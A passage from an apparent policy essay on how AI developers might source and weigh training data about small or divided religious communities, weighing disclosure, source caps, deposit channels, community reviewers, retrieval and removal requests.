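Disclosure can also be dangerous. Saudi Arabia arrested two volunteer editors of the Arabic Wikipedia in 2020, and its courts sentenced them to 32 and eight years in prison. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline forbids people investigating a conflict from revealing an editor's identity against that editor's wishes. Developers would need a similar exception. For example, a page could state that its author is a former member without giving a name that relatives would recognise.

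In the dispute, both websites already say who runs them, so the rule would admit both and leave the ratio unchanged. Users might not benefit from the disclosure either. The guideline describes a 2012 Munich court ruling that companies' edits to Wikipedia were covert advertising if they aimed to influence customers. The court reasoned that readers can't be expected to search discussion pages for an editor's affiliation. Someone who asks a chatbot about the community is even less likely to see a disclosure on the original page. Disclosure would help more if developers kept a label such as "from the community's archive" in the training text.

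**Capping coordinated sources** is the most direct answer to sheer volume, but the effect depends on what the cap measures. If no source may supply more than a share *c* of the pages about a subject, then

pages allowed = c / (1 − c) × pages by everyone else

Everyone else has written 100 pages about the community. With a cap of 50%, the developer would use 100 of the archive's 1,200 pages, and with a cap of 20% it would use 25. The two sides of the dispute would then be more evenly represented. But the same cut would apply to the undisputed pages about the fast, and could leave too few for a model to recall how it ends. If outsiders had written nothing, the cap would allow no pages, so the traditions that most need their own text would face the tightest limit.

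A cap on a source's share of the whole corpus avoids that problem. If the limit were one part in 100,000, a source could supply 59 million tokens of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, about 20 times the community's collection. State-coordinated wording in the Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues examined would exceed the limit more than a thousandfold. To enforce the cap, a developer would have to match wording across websites, as Waight and colleagues did, instead of relying on a list of official sites. The cap would restrain governments but would not help the former members.

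**A deposit channel** would let a community send its texts directly to a developer, with a note on who prepared them, what the licence allows and whom to contact about errors. This would avoid missed crawls, truncated PDFs and misidentified languages. The developer could also include the texts in midtraining, where a small collection makes up a larger share of the data than in pretraining.

*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers treat language as data and lose sight of the people who use it, partly because the companies may employ few speakers of the languages they model. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, favour partnerships in which communities also gain skills and technology. By that standard, an upload form alone would be another way to extract text. A developer could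 at least tell depositors which files it used and how often, since they can't find this out for themselves.

The first group to deposit data risks being treated as the community's official voice. Its elders might hear about the channel years before its former members do. Developers should therefore let anyone with first-hand knowledge use the channel, and should label each collection by its source instead of certifying one as authentic.

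**Community reviewers in post-training** could change a model's answers with far less text. In the fictional shipping experiment, 164 examples reversed most of a model's choices. But this also means a handful of reviewers could determine what every user reads about a religion. A panel of elders would probably approve the sentence about families staying in touch. A panel that also included former members and a scholar might settle on an answer that gives both accounts and attributes each.

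Review in every language would also take a lot of people. Smart and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 7,000 languages. Five reviewers for each, working ten hours apiece, would need 350,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work. A large company could pay for that once, but new models come out every few months. Reviewers may be more useful if they test models and report errors than if they write approved answers. A developer could then check each report against sources.

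**Relying on retrieval** keeps the source visible. In a dispute, an assistant can link to both sides' websites, and each side can correct its own page without waiting for a new model. Some publishers, such as Source Library, already welcome AI search but restrict training. Retrieval doesn't help when a model runs offline or answers from memory, and an assistant that opens only one page will repeat only one side. A developer could instruct its assistant to look for an account from someone outside a group's leadership before making claims about how the group treats people.

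Developers could sensibly combine these options by admitting ordinary public pages from every side, rejecting networks that hide common authorship, accepting labelled deposits and using retrieval for disputed claims. The community's pages would usually be enough to answer a question about the fast. A good answer about the treatment of people who leave would attribute each account to its source.

### Who speaks for a divided tradition?

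Anthropic chooses whom it consults. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that about 15 religious thinkers met the company in late March 2026, and that they were invited in different ways. Anthropic says participants came from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups in all, but as Fauria notes, it doesn't list the traditions, so outsiders can't check which branches of a religion took part. Sullivan's meeting included Christians from different denominations, which is better than having one person speak for Christianity.

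For a community of twenty thousand, a company might find only one person who answers email. That person may be the elder in charge, a scholar who studies the group, or a member who happens to speak English. Any of them could be well informed and still leave out a breakaway congregation.

The list of traditions is open to dispute. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religion, told Fauria that Buddhists and Hindus did not see themselves as belonging to clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. Smart and colleagues make a similar point about languages, whose speakers may disagree about a name, a spelling or where one language ends and another begins. If depositors pick their religion from a menu, the choices on it could settle a question that members still dispute.

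Developers can avoid some of this by never treating one contributor as the community's spokesperson. They can record who supplied each text and in what role, and let the breakaway congregation describe itself under its own name. They still have to decide how much space to give each account in a short answer, and neither headcount nor page count is a satisfactory guide. Fifteen former members are a tiny fraction of the community, but they may be most of the people who know what happens to those who leave.

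Paolo Carozza, a legal expert who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, fears the opposite risk, that AI "throws it all together" and each tradition loses what makes it distinctive. For example, an answer that blended the elders' and former members' accounts into "contact with former members varies" might be true, but neither side would recognise its own experience in it.

### May a group remove true but unwelcome history?

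The community can leave the dispute out of its own archive, but asking a developer to delete the former members' pages is a much bigger demand. The elders might appeal to the CARE principles, under which a people should have authority over data about itself. But the pages are also about the former members' lives, so the same principle gives them a claim. A developer should refuse to delete an account that is merely embarrassing or whose facts are honestly disputed.

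Other requests are more reasonable. A former member's memoir might include the secret words spoken over the lamp, or name a child. The developer could remove that passage and keep the rest. It could also act quickly on a plain error, as Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline allows the subjects of articles to do for serious mistakes or defamation.

Developers should treat secrecy claims with care, because a group can use them against its critics. In the 1990s the Church of Scientology went to court over confidential scriptures that critics, many of them former members, had posted online, saying it was defending its copyright. In 1995 its lawyers tried to get an internet discussion group about Scientology removed, which made the discussion group more popular. Developers should therefore remove only what a request justifies and publish how many requests they accept, without repeating the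 secret material.

A community may also accept that an event happened but object to how much attention it gets. If a court convicted one of its leaders of fraud in 1978, the community could fairly complain if half of every answer about the religion concerned the trial. A developer can address this by giving the trial less emphasis. But deleting the court records would leave users who ask about the trial with a wrong or empty answer.

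### Do permissive rules mainly help large institutions?

Institutions with more money can publish more, translate it into more languages and pay someone to keep it online. Rules that allow everything therefore tend to favour governments and large denominations. But publishing a lot doesn't guarantee a favourable portrayal, as the Jehovah's Witnesses' results in the conversion study showed.

Strict rules can favour large institutions. A large denomination has lawyers to read licence terms and staff to complete disclosure forms. The invented community has only volunteers, and the former members may not even have those. If a developer demanded proof of authorship for every page, it might lose the small websites first.

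Access to the companies is also unequal. Fauria reports that Meta, Google and Amazon have all met with the Vatican. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) announced the work of the four religious universities behind CEFE-AI. They can test dozens of models and get the results into the news. Tejeda y Moreno pointed out that Pagans, by contrast, can't tell from OpenAI's religion report how the company counts requests about their practices. A company that doesn't count questions about a faith is unlikely to notice when its models answer them badly.

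Developers could reduce the imbalance by taking on more of the work. They could accept deposits in any common file format, offer help in several languages and require detailed disclosure only from sources above a certain size. They could also pick small traditions at random for review each year, instead of waiting for the best-connected ones to complain. For each one, the developer would look for members, former members and independent scholars, and pay them for their time. With thousands of traditions, most would wait many years for a review, so a complaints address that someone reads would still matter more to the invented community.
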